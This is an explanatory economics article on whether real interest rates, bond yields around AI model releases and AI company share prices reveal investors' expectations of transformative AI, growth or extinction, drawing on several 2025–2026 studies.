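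One exception is that greater uncertainty can lower real rates even when expected growth rises. Suppose σ = 1 and AI has even odds of doubling or halving everyone's consumption next year. Average consumption will rise by 25%. A dollar will be worth half as much as today if consumption doubles and twice as much if it halves, so its average value will also rise by 25%. People will therefore pay more for a safe bond, and if the real rate was zero before, it will fall to −20%. Ordinary uncertainty matters much less. With the same σ, a standard deviation of 2 percentage points in yearly growth lowers the rate by only 0.02 points, while a standard deviation of 20 points lowers it by 2.

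Another exception arises if people care only about how their consumption compares with others'. If everyone's consumption rises by 30%, relative positions stay the same, and an extra dollar matters as much as before. People have no reason to save less, so the real interest rate doesn't change. Chow and colleagues point out that this is an extreme case. If people care even partly about their own standard of living, faster growth still raises rates.

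New goods could have a similar effect. With enough income, a person who can buy only food, clothes and candles will run out of good uses for money. But if AI leads to treatments that add decades of healthy life, even a very rich person may still value an extra dollar highly. The economist Philip Trammell has shown that new goods can keep marginal utility high forever, even as consumption grows without limit. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes the related objection that economic growth "is not really one thing".

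New goods seem a more serious problem than relative consumption, because people who expect transformative AI often expect it to invent things. The survey evidence helps only a little. Real rates tended to rise with expected growth even though ordinary growth also brings new goods, so new goods do not normally cancel the whole effect. But they might if AI produced an unusually large number of them.

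Extinction risk would raise rates even with relative consumption and new goods, because both effects depend on people being alive to value money in a rich future. In the example with a 10% chance of 30% growth, the ten-year rate rose by about one percentage point because a dollar became almost worthless to people who were so much richer. If new goods kept a dollar as valuable as it is today, the rate would barely rise. A 10% chance of extinction would still add 1.05 points, because the bond would have a 10% chance of being worthless.

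Low real rates would then be much weaker evidence against a coming boom than against expected extinction. They are not conclusive evidence against expected extinction either, because greater uncertainty can offset the rise in rates that either expectation would cause. In Barro's model, fear of a survivable disaster can do the same.

Real interest rates will not react to a coming boom or catastrophe if nobody expects it. Chow and colleagues note that ordinary households don't need to expect it as long as investors in financial markets do.

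### Halperin's view in 2026

Real rates have risen a good deal since the original post, but Halperin still does not think markets expect transformative AI soon. In the Justified Posteriors interview *Basil Halperin*, he put the ten-year real rate at 1.8% and the thirty-year rate at 2.6%. He said AI was probably not the reason for the rise, though it might have contributed a little.

Halperin prefers to look at several maturities because each reflects expectations over a different period. His two figures imply an average real rate of about 3.0% for years 11 to 30, since (30 × 2.6 − 10 × 1.8) / 20 = 3.0. That is close to the 2.8% that the 2023 model predicted without transformative AI. Part of the 3.0% is probably compensation for the risk of holding long-term bonds. If investors confidently expected explosive growth in the 2040s, the rate for those years should be much higher.

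In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said the thirty-year rate had reached 2.75% by March 31, 2026, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within historical norms. He argued that markets are pricing in little chance of 30% growth in the next five or ten years, and perhaps the next twenty. He considers a rapid acceleration quite possible in the longer run.

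He also says this method detects only extreme outcomes. Growth of 5% a year would be astonishing for the United States, but he thinks it would be hard to see in interest rates. If investors saw a 20% chance that growth would be 5% instead of 2% for the next decade, the formula implies that the ten-year real rate would rise by only about half a percentage point.

Halperin attributes most of the increase since the pandemic to inflation and monetary policy, and thinks borrowing by AI companies to build data centers has probably added to it. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) finds that AI news does not explain the rise in long-run real rates since 2020. Andrews and Farboodi found that real yields fell when new AI models came out. Yields should have risen if investors believed the argument and took the models as a sign that transformative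 AI was closer.

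## How bond yields moved when new AI models were released

Andrews and Farboodi found that yields on long-term U.S. government bonds fell around the release of major AI models and stayed lower for weeks, the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' argument implies.

### Thirty release dates

The July 2026 version of their study covers flagship models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. These four labs most often had models near the top of Arena, a leaderboard where people compare chatbots' answers. GPT-4 and the first Claude came out on the same day, so the 31 releases fall on 30 dates, 16 of them in 2025.

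Andrews and Farboodi chose model releases over events such as earnings reports because a new model is mainly news about technology. They measured yields from 15 or 30 trading days before each release to the same number of days after it (about three or six weeks on either side), starting early because some outsiders see a model before the public does.

With so many releases, the windows overlap. November 19, 2025 was the first trading day after Gemini 3 Pro came out, the second after Grok 4.1, the fifth after GPT-5.1 and the fifteenth before GPT-5.2. Andrews and Farboodi treat the change in yields on such a day as the sum of four effects, one from each release, which depend on where the day falls in that release's window. They use a regression to find the daily effects that best fit the whole period, then add them up from the start of the window to get the total effect of a release. This assumes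 that all releases have the same effect, which is unlikely, but they argue that ignoring the overlap would be worse.

In a simple average over the 30 dates, yields fell by more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities. The regression shows a similar pattern, with most of the decline starting 10 to 15 trading days before the release.

Yields move every day for many reasons, so they could also fall around a set of random dates. Andrews and Farboodi used two tests to see how often that would happen. In the permutation test, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per calendar year as the real releases, and repeated the regression on each set. This test assumes that laboratories release models at random times within a year, which is wrong if one laboratory rushes out a model in response to another's.

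The time-shift test avoids that assumption. It keeps the release dates fixed and shifts the yield data forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days, so clusters of releases stay together. It assumes that yields behave similarly throughout the period. It also needs data from long after each release, so it excludes the eight dates after July 7, 2025.

Each p-value in the table is the probability of a change at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect and the test's assumptions were right.

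| Test and window | 10-year Treasury | 10-year TIPS | All maturities, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation, 15 days | Below 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.039 |
| Permutation, 30 days | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.132 |
| Time shift, 15 days | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.080 |
| Time shift, 30 days | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.150 |

The last column is the most important because it corrects for testing 12 yields, which gave Andrews and Farboodi 12 chances of a lucky result. The correction compares the most extreme change at any maturity with the most extreme change in each set of random dates or shifted data. Only one of the four corrected results is significant at the 5% level. Andrews and Farboodi also tried two windows, and they note that doubling the smaller p-value allows for this. The doubled p-values are 0.078 for the permutation test and 0.16 for the time-shift test. For all 30 releases together, the evidence is suggestive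 but not strong.

### Good and bad news about AI progress

A release can impress or disappoint people. To tell which, Andrews and Farboodi used forecasts from Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events. The volunteers forecast when the first general AI system will arrive, meaning a single system that can pass a demanding Turing test, control robots and do well on tests of knowledge. Over the 15 trading days on either side of each release date, the median forecast moved earlier for 17 dates and later for 13.

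The fall in yields came mostly from the 17 releases that brought the forecast forward. For these releases, the corrected p-values for the shorter and longer windows are 0.007 and 0.040 in the permutation test, and 0.030 and 0.120 in the time-shift test. For the other 13 releases, all corrected p-values are at least 0.74.

A significant result for one group and an insignificant result for the other do not prove that the groups differ. A more direct test ranks the releases by how far the forecast date moved and by how far yields moved, then compares the two rankings. For ten-year TIPS, the rank correlation (1 would mean identical rankings) is 0.61 with the shorter window and 0.22 with the longer one. The corrected p-value across all maturities is 0.003 with the shorter window and 0.441 with the longer one.

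Even the result for the shorter window is probably less certain than its p-value suggests. Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro came out a day apart, so the changes in yields and forecasts were almost the same for both. The test counts them as two independent observations, although they are closer to one.

It is also odd that yields did not rise around the 13 releases that pushed the forecast back. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases were not really bad news. On another Metaculus question, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the 17 releases and 0.5 points around the 13. But that probability was above 95% by autumn 2023, so nearly all the difference comes from a few early releases.

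The choice of forecast matters too. In the September 2025 version, Andrews and Farboodi found that forecasts for less demanding "weakly general" AI typically moved to earlier dates around releases. Forecasts on the question they now use to divide the releases showed no clear change in either direction.

Share prices did not show the same pattern. For both groups of releases, the S&P 500 and Nvidia mostly moved as they would around random dates. This is weak evidence that releases had no effect on Nvidia. If its shares typically move by 3% a day, the standard deviation of their change is about 23% over a 61-day window and almost 6% for the average of 17 separate windows. An average gain of 10% could therefore be hard to distinguish from chance.

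### Open and closed models

The four laboratories in the main sample keep their flagship models closed, so customers can use them but not download them. Others, such as Meta and DeepSeek, have released open models by publishing their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can run and modify them. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) compared 24 closed releases with 23 open ones between late 2022 and 2025.

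| Change from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after | Closed models | Open models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-year Treasury yield | Down 13–18 basis points | Up 11–15 | 27–30 |
| 30-year TIPS yield | Down 7–10 basis points | Up 7–9 | 15–18 |

The fall in yields after closed releases and the gap between closed and open releases are the most reliable results. The rise after open releases is harder to distinguish from chance, especially in TIPS. Across all 47 releases combined, the effect on yields is close to zero.

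Open model releases had the opposite effect on yields from closed ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that yields react to AI progress as such. Both types use similar technology, and Metaculus forecasts moved in much the same way around both. Open models tend to be less capable, which might explain a weaker effect but does not obviously explain an opposite one. Björkegren found that neither a model's performance nor its distance from the best model of the day explained the difference. Among open models, whether the developer was Chinese also made no clear difference.

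Björkegren suggests that open models may lead a wider range of companies to borrow and invest, which would push yields up. Open and closed releases might also have coincided with different economic news. In this larger sample, yields did not clearly depend on whether Metaculus forecasts moved earlier or later, although Andrews and Farboodi found that they did among closed models. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their own sample, yields still fell around releases that moved the forecast earlier, but the result was less statistically significant.

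### Three-day windows

Over a window of 31 or 61 trading days, unrelated news about inflation, jobs or banks can also move yields. Christensen and Rudebusch criticize the long windows for this reason, and argue that investors with money at stake have a strong incentive to react quickly. They looked only at the three trading days around each of 26 releases up to September 2025.

The main quantity studied was r*, the real short-term interest rate that should prevail once temporary shocks have passed. The four estimates of r* come from models of the prices of Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), and some models also use ordinary Treasury yields. The models estimate the average short-term real rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead, after removing the extra return they demand for holding long-term bonds. Two also remove the extra return for holding bonds that are harder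 to sell.

During the AI windows, each of the four estimates of r* fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points. Three of these declines are significant at the 10% level, and one of those at the 5% level. Over all days, the estimates rose by an average of 116 basis points between their lows in 2020 or 2021 and September 2025.

The short windows roughly show how much of the fall happens close to a release. The ten-year Treasury yield fell by an average of 1.32 basis points a day over the 75 days in these windows, or about 99 basis points in total and 3.8 per release. The effect is therefore still present in short windows, but it is much smaller than in long ones.

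Not all of a fall in yields means that investors expect lower interest rates. Over the same short windows, the TIPS yield for the period five to ten years ahead fell by a total of about 63 basis points, while r* for that period fell by an average of only 28. If the models are right, more than half of the fall came from investors demanding less compensation for risk or poor liquidity. (The 63-point fall is not statistically significant, so this comparison is very rough.)

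Long-term rates also fell around events other than AI releases. In three-day windows around Federal Reserve meetings, the estimates of r* fell by an average of 23 basis points from their lows to September 2025, nearly as much as around AI releases. The rise in r* happened on other days. Andrews and Farboodi checked whether the Federal Reserve's calendar could explain their result by drawing their random dates only from its meetings. The fall around the 17 releases remained significant for long-term bonds, as it did when they used the dates of technology conferences, Treasury auctions, or reports on inflation, jobs and retail sales.

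### Few events and early leaks

With only 30 release dates, one unrelated crisis can shift the average. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on March 10, 2023, four days before GPT-4 and Claude came out, and investors who fear a banking crisis tend to buy government bonds, which lowers yields. If the collapse lowered yields by 60 basis points in that window, it would lower the average change by 2 basis points across 30 releases, or by 4 across 15.

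Andrews and Farboodi repeated their analysis leaving out each date in turn, then every possible pair and trio of dates. Leaving out any single date, including the one after the bank's collapse, made little difference. Leaving out certain pairs or trios made the result statistically insignificant, but yields still fell around the releases that brought forecasts forward. Yields also fell around such releases in late 2022 to 2023, in 2024 and in 2025. The bank's collapse therefore can't explain the whole result.

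The crowding of releases in 2025 is a harder problem. Sixteen windows of 61 trading days total 976 days, in a year with about 250, so an average day fell inside roughly four windows. That leaves few ordinary days for comparison, and the results depend heavily on assuming that the effects of releases add up.

Early leaks could explain why yields began to fall before the releases. METR, an organization that tests AI models, had access to a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before the public, and the American and British AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. Andrews and Farboodi point out that leaks before the window would make the measured effect too small. But most of the fall began two or three weeks before the release, which is early for a leak to reach enough bond investors to move the Treasury market. Björkegren notes that on Polymarket, a prediction market, the odds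 for the week of GPT-5's release began to rise only four days before. Information about a model's abilities can spread earlier than information about its release date, but a fall that starts this early could also come from unrelated news.

### How the study changed

Andrews and Farboodi changed their sample and methods considerably over a year. The first version was *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025).

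| | July 2025 | September 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | Five, including DeepSeek | Five, including DeepSeek | Four, without DeepSeek |
| Period | 2023–2024 | 2023–2024 | November 2022–December 2025 |
| Release dates used | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Main measure | Mean | Median | Regression |
| p-value for 10-year Treasury yield, 15-day window | 0.032 | 0.150 | Below 0.005 |

All three versions found that yields fell by about ten basis points or more, so the direction of the result does not depend on one choice of sample, but its statistical significance does. The first two versions left out 2025 because of the tariff news that year, and the third includes it. The fall was smaller in 2024 than in 2023, and in 2024 it was no longer significant by the end of the window.

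Some of the release dates also changed. The 2025 versions dated Google's Gemini 2.0 to December 11, 2024, but the 2026 version uses January 30, 2025. Christensen and Rudebusch went back to the December date, citing Google's record of its releases. The two dates are more than 30 trading days apart, so even the longer window around the later date does not include the earlier one. Changing one date out of 30 is unlikely to change the main result, but it shows that researchers can disagree about when a model was released.

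Both 2025 versions also reported that yields moved no further than usual around releases, but more often downward. Andrews and Farboodi had expected unusually large movements in both directions, because some models would impress investors and others would disappoint them. However, a test that compares only the size of movements could easily miss an effect as large as the one they found. If the change in a yield over 30 trading days has a standard deviation of 40 basis points, its average size, ignoring direction, is about 32 basis points. A consistent fall of 12 basis points would raise that only to about 33.

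### Did investors become less worried about extinction?

Fear of extinction should raise yields, so a fall in yields after each release could mean that the new model made investors less afraid. To test this, Andrews and Farboodi compared the price of an ordinary Treasury bond with the price of an inflation-linked one that pays on the same date. A change in the chance of extinction, or of abundance so great that money no longer matters, would move both prices by the same percentage and leave their ratio unchanged.

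The price of ordinary bonds relative to inflation-linked ones rose over the 61-day window, and the change was significant at the 10% level for maturities of nine years or more. A change in the odds of extinction therefore can't fully explain the fall in yields. The most natural explanation for the rise in relative prices is that investors expected less inflation in the long run.

The test does not rule out a change in the odds of extinction, because expected inflation could have fallen at the same time. Ordinary Treasury bonds are also easier to trade than inflation-linked ones, and changes in how much investors value this could also move the ratio. In addition, the ratio and the yields changed most clearly around different releases. Expected inflation, measured by the gap between the two yields, fell at all maturities around the 13 releases that pushed the Metaculus forecast back, when yields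 barely changed. Around the 17 releases that brought the forecast forward, the fall was marginally significant only at the longest maturities. The test is therefore less convincing for these 17 releases, which account for most of the fall in yields.

To estimate how far beliefs would have had to change, Andrews and Farboodi used a simple model of saving and the real interest rates that bond prices imply for years 11 to 20. More uncertainty about growth would lower the rates for distant years more than those for nearer ones, because its effects build up over time. They found almost no such tilt, only an average fall of 0.098 percentage points per release. If marginal utility is inversely proportional to the square of consumption, the model gives:

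−0.098 = change in yearly chance of an extreme outcome + 2 × change in expected growth

If only growth expectations changed, the average release lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points. If only the chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or limitless plenty) changed, the average release lowered that yearly chance by 0.098 points. Both could also have changed. For example, investors could have raised their expectations of annual growth by 0.05 points if they also lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.2 points.

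Over 30 releases, these changes add up to 1.47 percentage points of annual growth, or 2.93 points of yearly extinction probability. For the probability to fall that far, investors must have started with a yearly chance of at least 2.93%, or about 45% over 20 years, unless news between releases pushed it back up. The thirty-year real yield was only 1.6% at the end of 2022. If that yield included a 2.93% extinction risk, it would have been about −1.3% without the risk, even though the economy was growing.

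Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that the estimates are surprisingly large and that some of the model's assumptions are implausible. They also discuss ways yields could fall without investors expecting slower growth. For example, Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) suggest in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that good news about AI could make government debt safer.

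## Why bond yields can fall on news of AI progress, and why they rose in 2026

Good news about AI lowers bond yields in several economic models that account for its different effects on shareholders, workers and governments. AI could make shareholders richer and people who live on wages poorer, and it would change how much tax governments collect. The argument that AI should raise real interest rates leaves out these differences because it is based on treating the economy as one household, which gets richer when output grows.

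### Workers who own no shares

Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has published two models that make opposite predictions about interest rates. In the 2026 model, AI automates most human labor, and some households depend on wages and cannot invest in shares or other risky assets. They expect AI to take their income, so they save more in safe assets, which pushes up bond prices. According to the abstract on Marginal Revolution, the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero while economic growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, and the equity premium grows from 6% to more than 20%.

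This is consistent with the basic formula for real rates, which depends on the consumption growth of the people who buy the bonds. Suppose impatience is 1% and σ = 1. If everyone's consumption grows by 11% a year, the real rate is 12%, but if bond buyers expect their own consumption to shrink by 1% a year, the real rate is zero.

It is harder to explain why shareholders would accept a zero rate. Their consumption is growing fast, so they should want to borrow at zero and spend the money now, which would push the rate back up. For the rate to stay at zero, either nobody will lend to them or they are afraid of large losses. With σ = 1, a shareholder who expects 11% consumption growth will accept a zero rate only if the standard deviation of that growth is about 49 percentage points. A premium above 20% suggests that shareholders in the model do face very large risks. *Wealth Inequality, Labor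 Market Arrangements and the Secular Decline* offers a related explanation for the fall in real rates over past decades, in which fewer people came to own the capital and their consumption became more volatile.

If Maresca's 2026 model is right, wage earners should save more as AI improves. Christensen and Rudebusch found no support in saving rates for the similar idea that AI makes people save more as a precaution, although national figures could hide a change among wage earners. Maresca's model is also hard to test with bonds. In the model, yields fall only slightly at every maturity even if AI spreads very quickly, so Treasury yields could look almost normal just before an economic transformation.

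### A race to own AI

Maresca's earlier model, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), produces much higher rates. When AI arrives, it replaces all human labor, and productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year. Each household gets a share of the AI labor proportional to (k/K)^λ, where k is the capital it owns at that moment and K is the average. If λ is 0, every household gets the same share, and the model matches Chow and colleagues' model without extinction. If λ is 1, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labor.

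Owning capital is therefore worth more than the income it earns. Suppose a $100 machine will earn $3 next year and also gives its owner a claim on future AI labor worth $7. The owner won't sell the machine and lend out the $100 at less than 10% interest. Each household tries to get ahead of the others, but none succeeds because they all start with the same wealth and save the same amount.

The table shows real interest rates in the first year of the model, using two forecasts of when AI will arrive.

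| Source of forecast | 1-year rate, λ = 0 | 1-year rate, λ = 1 | 30-year rate, λ = 0 | 30-year rate, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra | 3.05% | 9.85% | 7.21% | 12.22% |
| Metaculus | 3.07% | 16.34% | 5.66% | 12.47% |

With λ = 1, households initially save around 80% of what the economy produces, which Maresca admits is extreme. Actual short-term rates are far from those in the model. The two-year Treasury yield was 4.86% on December 2, 2026, before subtracting inflation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026).

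The high rates depend on the assumption that only capital, and not bonds, gives a household a claim on AI labor. If total wealth counted, lenders would not need extra interest to hold bonds instead of machines. Both would earn the same return, and households' extra saving to claim AI labor would push that return down, lowering interest rates. Maresca says the two models "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities", according to Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*. Because rates could rise or fall within that range, any inference from bond yields requires a theory of who will own AI.

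### Wealthy owners who save more

Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, describes an economy in which real rates rise during an AI investment boom and end up lower than they were before it. AI does work that people used to do, so more of the economy's income goes to the owners of capital. They value wealth itself as well as the spending it allows, so they accept a lower return as they get richer. In the long run, the real rate is ρ / (1 + θW), where ρ is impatience, W is the owners' wealth and θ measures how much they value wealth itself. If ρ is 4%, a rise in θW from 1 to 3 lowers the rate from 2% to 1%.

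The economy in this model can settle with either a little AI capital or a lot. Investors who valued capital correctly would never pay enough to move it from little to a lot, but excessively optimistic investors can. High share prices encourage companies to build more AI capital, which raises real interest rates because people must postpone consumption. If investors lose their optimism after companies have built enough, share prices fall but the economy keeps the capital. If they lose it too early, the economy returns to having little AI capital. Workers earn higher wages when there is more capital, but a smaller share of total income.

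Caballero attributes the fall in yields around model releases to news of a future with more capital and lower rates. But during a boom, near-term rates should rise while distant ones fall, and Christensen and Rudebusch's figures imply that near-term real rates fell more than distant ones. In their three-day windows around releases, the ten-year TIPS yield fell by an average of 1.29 basis points a day and the yield for years six to ten fell by 0.84, which implies a fall of about 1.7 for the first five years. These averages are imprecise, and the 0.84 is not statistically significant. The numbers in Caballero's model are only illustrative, so it predicts the direction of each change but not its size.

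### Safer government debt

Kung, Lustig and Paron argue that faster growth makes Treasury bonds safer. Taxes minus non-interest spending ultimately pay for the bonds, and growth affects taxes much more than spending. By the Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb, if productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points lower for a decade, the government loses $572 billion in revenue, while mandatory spending, such as Social Security and Medicare, falls by only $43 billion.

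They estimate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt and lower nominal Treasury yields by about 70 basis points, though elsewhere in the same post they put the fall at 101 basis points. The $1.3 trillion estimate assumes that real interest rates rise with growth. If rates stayed fixed, the gain would be $2.5 trillion.

At 70 basis points per 0.1 points of growth, the reported nine-basis-point fall around AI releases would require expected growth to rise by only 0.013 points. That small a change is plausible, but the sensitivity is hard to believe, because it implies that half a point of extra growth would lower yields by 3.5 percentage points. If growth affected yields that strongly, yields should fall sharply whenever forecasters become more optimistic. Chow and colleagues found a weak tendency for yields to rise instead across 89 countries, though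 they had adjusted for default risk.

The estimate also depends on budgets far in the future. Kung, Lustig and Paron calculate that the next 30 years of budgets have a present value of minus $12.5 trillion, so the debt's entire $32 trillion value depends on budgets after 2055. Congress could also give the extra revenue away, as it did with the surpluses of the late 1990s. Bove (2026) reports another estimate, from economists at Brookings and the Federal Reserve, in which AI reduces the deficit by $2.2 trillion by 2036, but disruption from AI could erase more than half of that. If AI moves income from wages to capital, as Maresca and Caballero assume, the average tax rate could fall too.

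The table compares what good news about AI should do in each case.

| Reason | Treasury yields | Other evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| People expect to be richer | Rise | People save less |
| Households race to own AI | Rise | People save more, and loans pay more than machines earn |
| Wage earners can't buy shares | Fall slightly | Wage earners save more, and the equity premium rises |
| Wealthy owners save more | Rise during the boom, then fall | Near-term yields rise compared with distant ones |
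| Government debt becomes safer | Fall | Investors demand less extra return on long-term bonds |

Safer government debt can explain only part of the fall in yields around AI model releases. It should reduce the extra return investors demand on long-term Treasury bonds, but faster growth should still raise the short-term real rates they expect. Christensen and Rudebusch's estimates of those expected rates also fell. Maresca's 2026 model is consistent with a small fall in both the extra return and expected rates, but disappointment with the new AI models would be too.

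### The rise in 2026

Yields rose much more during 2026 than they had fallen around any release. On August 14, Robertson (2026) reported in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* that the thirty-year U.S. real yield was around 3%, near an 18-year high. Ten-year real yields in Britain and Germany were around their highest in more than a decade.

| Date in 2026 | Ten-year U.S. real yield |
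|---|---|
| November 6 | 2.63% |
| November 13 | 2.91% |
| November 16 | 2.92% |
| December 2 | 2.91% |
| December 4 | 2.90% |

The November figures come from the Treasury series that EconoTimes reports, and the last figure comes from Vizer (2026), *10-Year Treasury Yield History*. Vizer also finds that the ordinary ten-year yield rose by 0.90 percentage points over the year to December 4, and that the real yield accounted for all of the rise. The economist Menzie Chinn noticed the same pattern in September (Chinn, 2026, *Is It Real?*). Investors were demanding a higher return after inflation, so fear of inflation was not the main cause.

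### Borrowing to build data centers

Robertson reports that companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in the whole of 2025. Their total investment is much larger. According to Wachter and Wachter (2026), capital spending by the five largest builders of AI infrastructure was $155 billion in 2022 and is forecast to be $755 billion in 2026.

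This spending can raise real rates even if nobody expects transformative AI. Suppose a company can build a data center for $100 million and expects it to earn $26 million a year, after running costs, for the five years before its chips are obsolete. The return is just over 9% a year, so the company gains if it can borrow at a lower rate. To expect that income, it only has to believe that enough customers will pay for chatbots and coding tools.

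If many companies make the same calculation, they compete with homebuilders, manufacturers and governments for a limited supply of savings. Real rates rise until some borrowers give up or people save more. Paying for the data center out of profits has a similar effect, because shareholders could otherwise have lent that money.

The formula for real rates still holds in this case. People who lend more spend less today, so their consumption grows faster afterwards. With σ = 1, consumption growth of 3% instead of 2% is enough to support a real rate one percentage point higher. A rise of that size indicates that capital is scarce, as it could be in any investment boom.

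### Deficits and the November sell-off

The economist Robin Brooks thinks government debt is a better explanation. The U.S. budget deficit was heading for about $1.9 trillion in 2026, and Brooks argues that government borrowing is much larger relative to its past than company borrowing is. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) used the fall in AI shares after the midterm elections as a test. If data centers had pushed up long-term yields, worries about restrictions on data centers should have brought those yields down. Two-year and ten-year yields did fall that week, but the yield that bond prices implied for years 11 to 20 did not.

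Brooks also points to the jobs report on November 6, which showed 165,000 new jobs when forecasters expected 70,000. The two-year yield rose by five basis points, and Brooks argues that it would have risen less if investors thought U.S. growth depended on AI.

The test is hard to interpret. Companies are borrowing for data centers now and will continue over the next few years, so this borrowing should mainly affect shorter yields, which were the ones that fell. But those yields could also have fallen because investors buy safe bonds when shares drop, as they did on November 16, according to Dow Jones' *Treasury Yields Fall, German Bunds' Tick Higher* (2026). Weaker prospects for AI could also move the distant yield in either direction. They would lower it by reducing the demand for capital but, by Kung, Lustig and Paron's argument, raise it by making the debt riskier. The election itself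 may also have changed what investors expected of future budgets.

Past responses to budget news suggest that deficits explain only part of the rise. Christensen and Rudebusch measured changes in yields around 52 pieces of fiscal news from 2020 to September 2025, including election results and cost estimates for new laws. The news accounted for about a fifth of the rise in their estimates of r*, the long-run real short-term rate. The ordinary ten-year yield rose 65 basis points in total around the same events, or about three basis points for each percentage point of GDP added to projected federal debt. At that rate, a rise of 90 basis points would require projected debt to grow by 30% of GDP in one year, compared with about 20% over the whole period they studied.

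Investors can lose confidence suddenly, so the past relation may not hold. But a fiscal risk premium should appear as extra compensation for holding long-term bonds. The housing economist Tom Lawler compared three models that separate this compensation from expected short-term rates (EconoTimes, *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise*, 2026). In all three, expected short-term rates accounted for much of the 2026 rise, but estimates of the extra compensation's contribution varied.

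### Central banks, growth and extinction

Lawler's result fits a monetary policy explanation. By December 1, markets had fully priced in a Federal Reserve rate increase on December 9, according to Dow Jones' *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026). If investors expect the real short-term rate to be two percentage points higher for three years, the ten-year real yield should rise by 0.6 points and the thirty-year yield by only 0.2. The ten-year real yield jumped 0.28 points between November 6 and 13, after inflation data and comments from Fed officials who favored higher rates.

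Fed officials disagree about how AI could affect monetary policy. Christensen and Rudebusch quote Fed Governor Michael Barr, who expects investment in AI to raise the real interest rate that keeps the economy in balance. Fed Chair Kevin Warsh expects AI to lower costs and inflation, which would leave room for lower rates.

Investors may also expect faster growth. To explain the past year's rise in yields, they would have to raise their forecast of annual growth over the next ten years by 0.9 percentage points if σ = 1, or by about 1.7 points under the weaker relation in Chow and colleagues' data. But expected growth could rise much more than this with the same effect on yields if the outlook also became riskier. Wachter and Wachter model an economy in which AI raises expected long-run growth to about 7% a year, but with a wide range of outcomes. Without that risk, and with σ = 1, an increase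 in growth from 2% to 7% would add five points to the safe rate. In their model it adds only about half a point, because people save more to protect themselves against the bad outcomes.

The rise could reflect fear of extinction, but other evidence suggests more ordinary causes. The ten-year real yield rose by 0.9 percentage points, as it would if investors had added almost nine percentage points to the chance of extinction within ten years. Inflation compensation changed little, which also fits, since extinction would reduce the value of ordinary and inflation-linked bonds equally. But any other cause of higher real rates would fit too. Share prices were at record highs in August, when real yields were already high, and the investors Robertson interviewed talked about bond sales, deficits, growth and central banks.

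Yields at different maturities also suggest a more ordinary cause, such as central-bank policy or a building boom. Real yields of about 3% on thirty-year bonds in August and 2.63% to 2.92% on ten-year bonds since November imply an average real rate of 3.0% to 3.2% for years 11 to 30. Halperin's figures from earlier in the year gave 3.0%. Most of the rise therefore seems to be in rates for the next decade, as we would expect from either cause. This is only a rough check because the two yields are from different dates, and investors who feared extinction within a few years could produce the same pattern.

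### What a real yield of 2.9% can rule out

Suppose people expect ordinary growth of 1.5% a year, σ is 1 and they are not impatient. Growth then accounts for 1.5 points of a 2.9% real yield and leaves 1.4 points, which would correspond to a 13% chance of extinction within ten years. If deficits and data centers add one point to the yield, the remaining 0.4 points would correspond to a 4% chance. If precautionary saving instead takes one point off the yield, the chance could be as high as 21%. We can't tell from the yield which of these is closest to what investors believe.

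The real yield is more informative about very high probabilities of extinction. A 50% chance of extinction within ten years would add 6.9 percentage points, so the real yield should be at least 8.4%. For it to be 2.9%, other forces would have to subtract 5.5 points. That would take five or six forces of about one point each, all lowering the yield.

However, fear of disasters that people survive could be almost enough by itself to keep yields low, even if investors also feared extinction. By Barro's figures, a 1% yearly chance of such a disaster roughly cancels the effect on yields of a 5% yearly chance of extinction. A yield of 2.9% is therefore strong evidence against the idea that investors fear only extinction, but much weaker evidence that they are not afraid of AI.

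## What the share prices of AI companies include and leave out

The share prices of AI companies are harder to interpret than government bond yields as evidence of beliefs about AI, though they seem more direct. Shareholders will receive part of whatever AI earns, while AI affects government bonds only through the whole economy. But a bond promises fixed payments, so its yield depends mostly on how much people value money at different dates. A share's price also depends on how much the company will pay, and AI could change both at once. *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix to a 2023 post by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, calls the attempt "simply futile".

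### Why shares are harder to read than bonds

If a company's dividends grow at a steady rate g and investors discount them at a rate r, its shares are worth next year's dividend divided by r − g. If AI makes the whole economy grow faster, g rises, but so does r, according to the formula for real interest rates. Which effect is larger depends on σ, which measures how willing people are to let their consumption vary. The table leaves out risk and uses an impatience rate of 4% a year.

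| σ | Price-dividend ratio with 2% growth | Price-dividend ratio with 4% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.7 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 50 |

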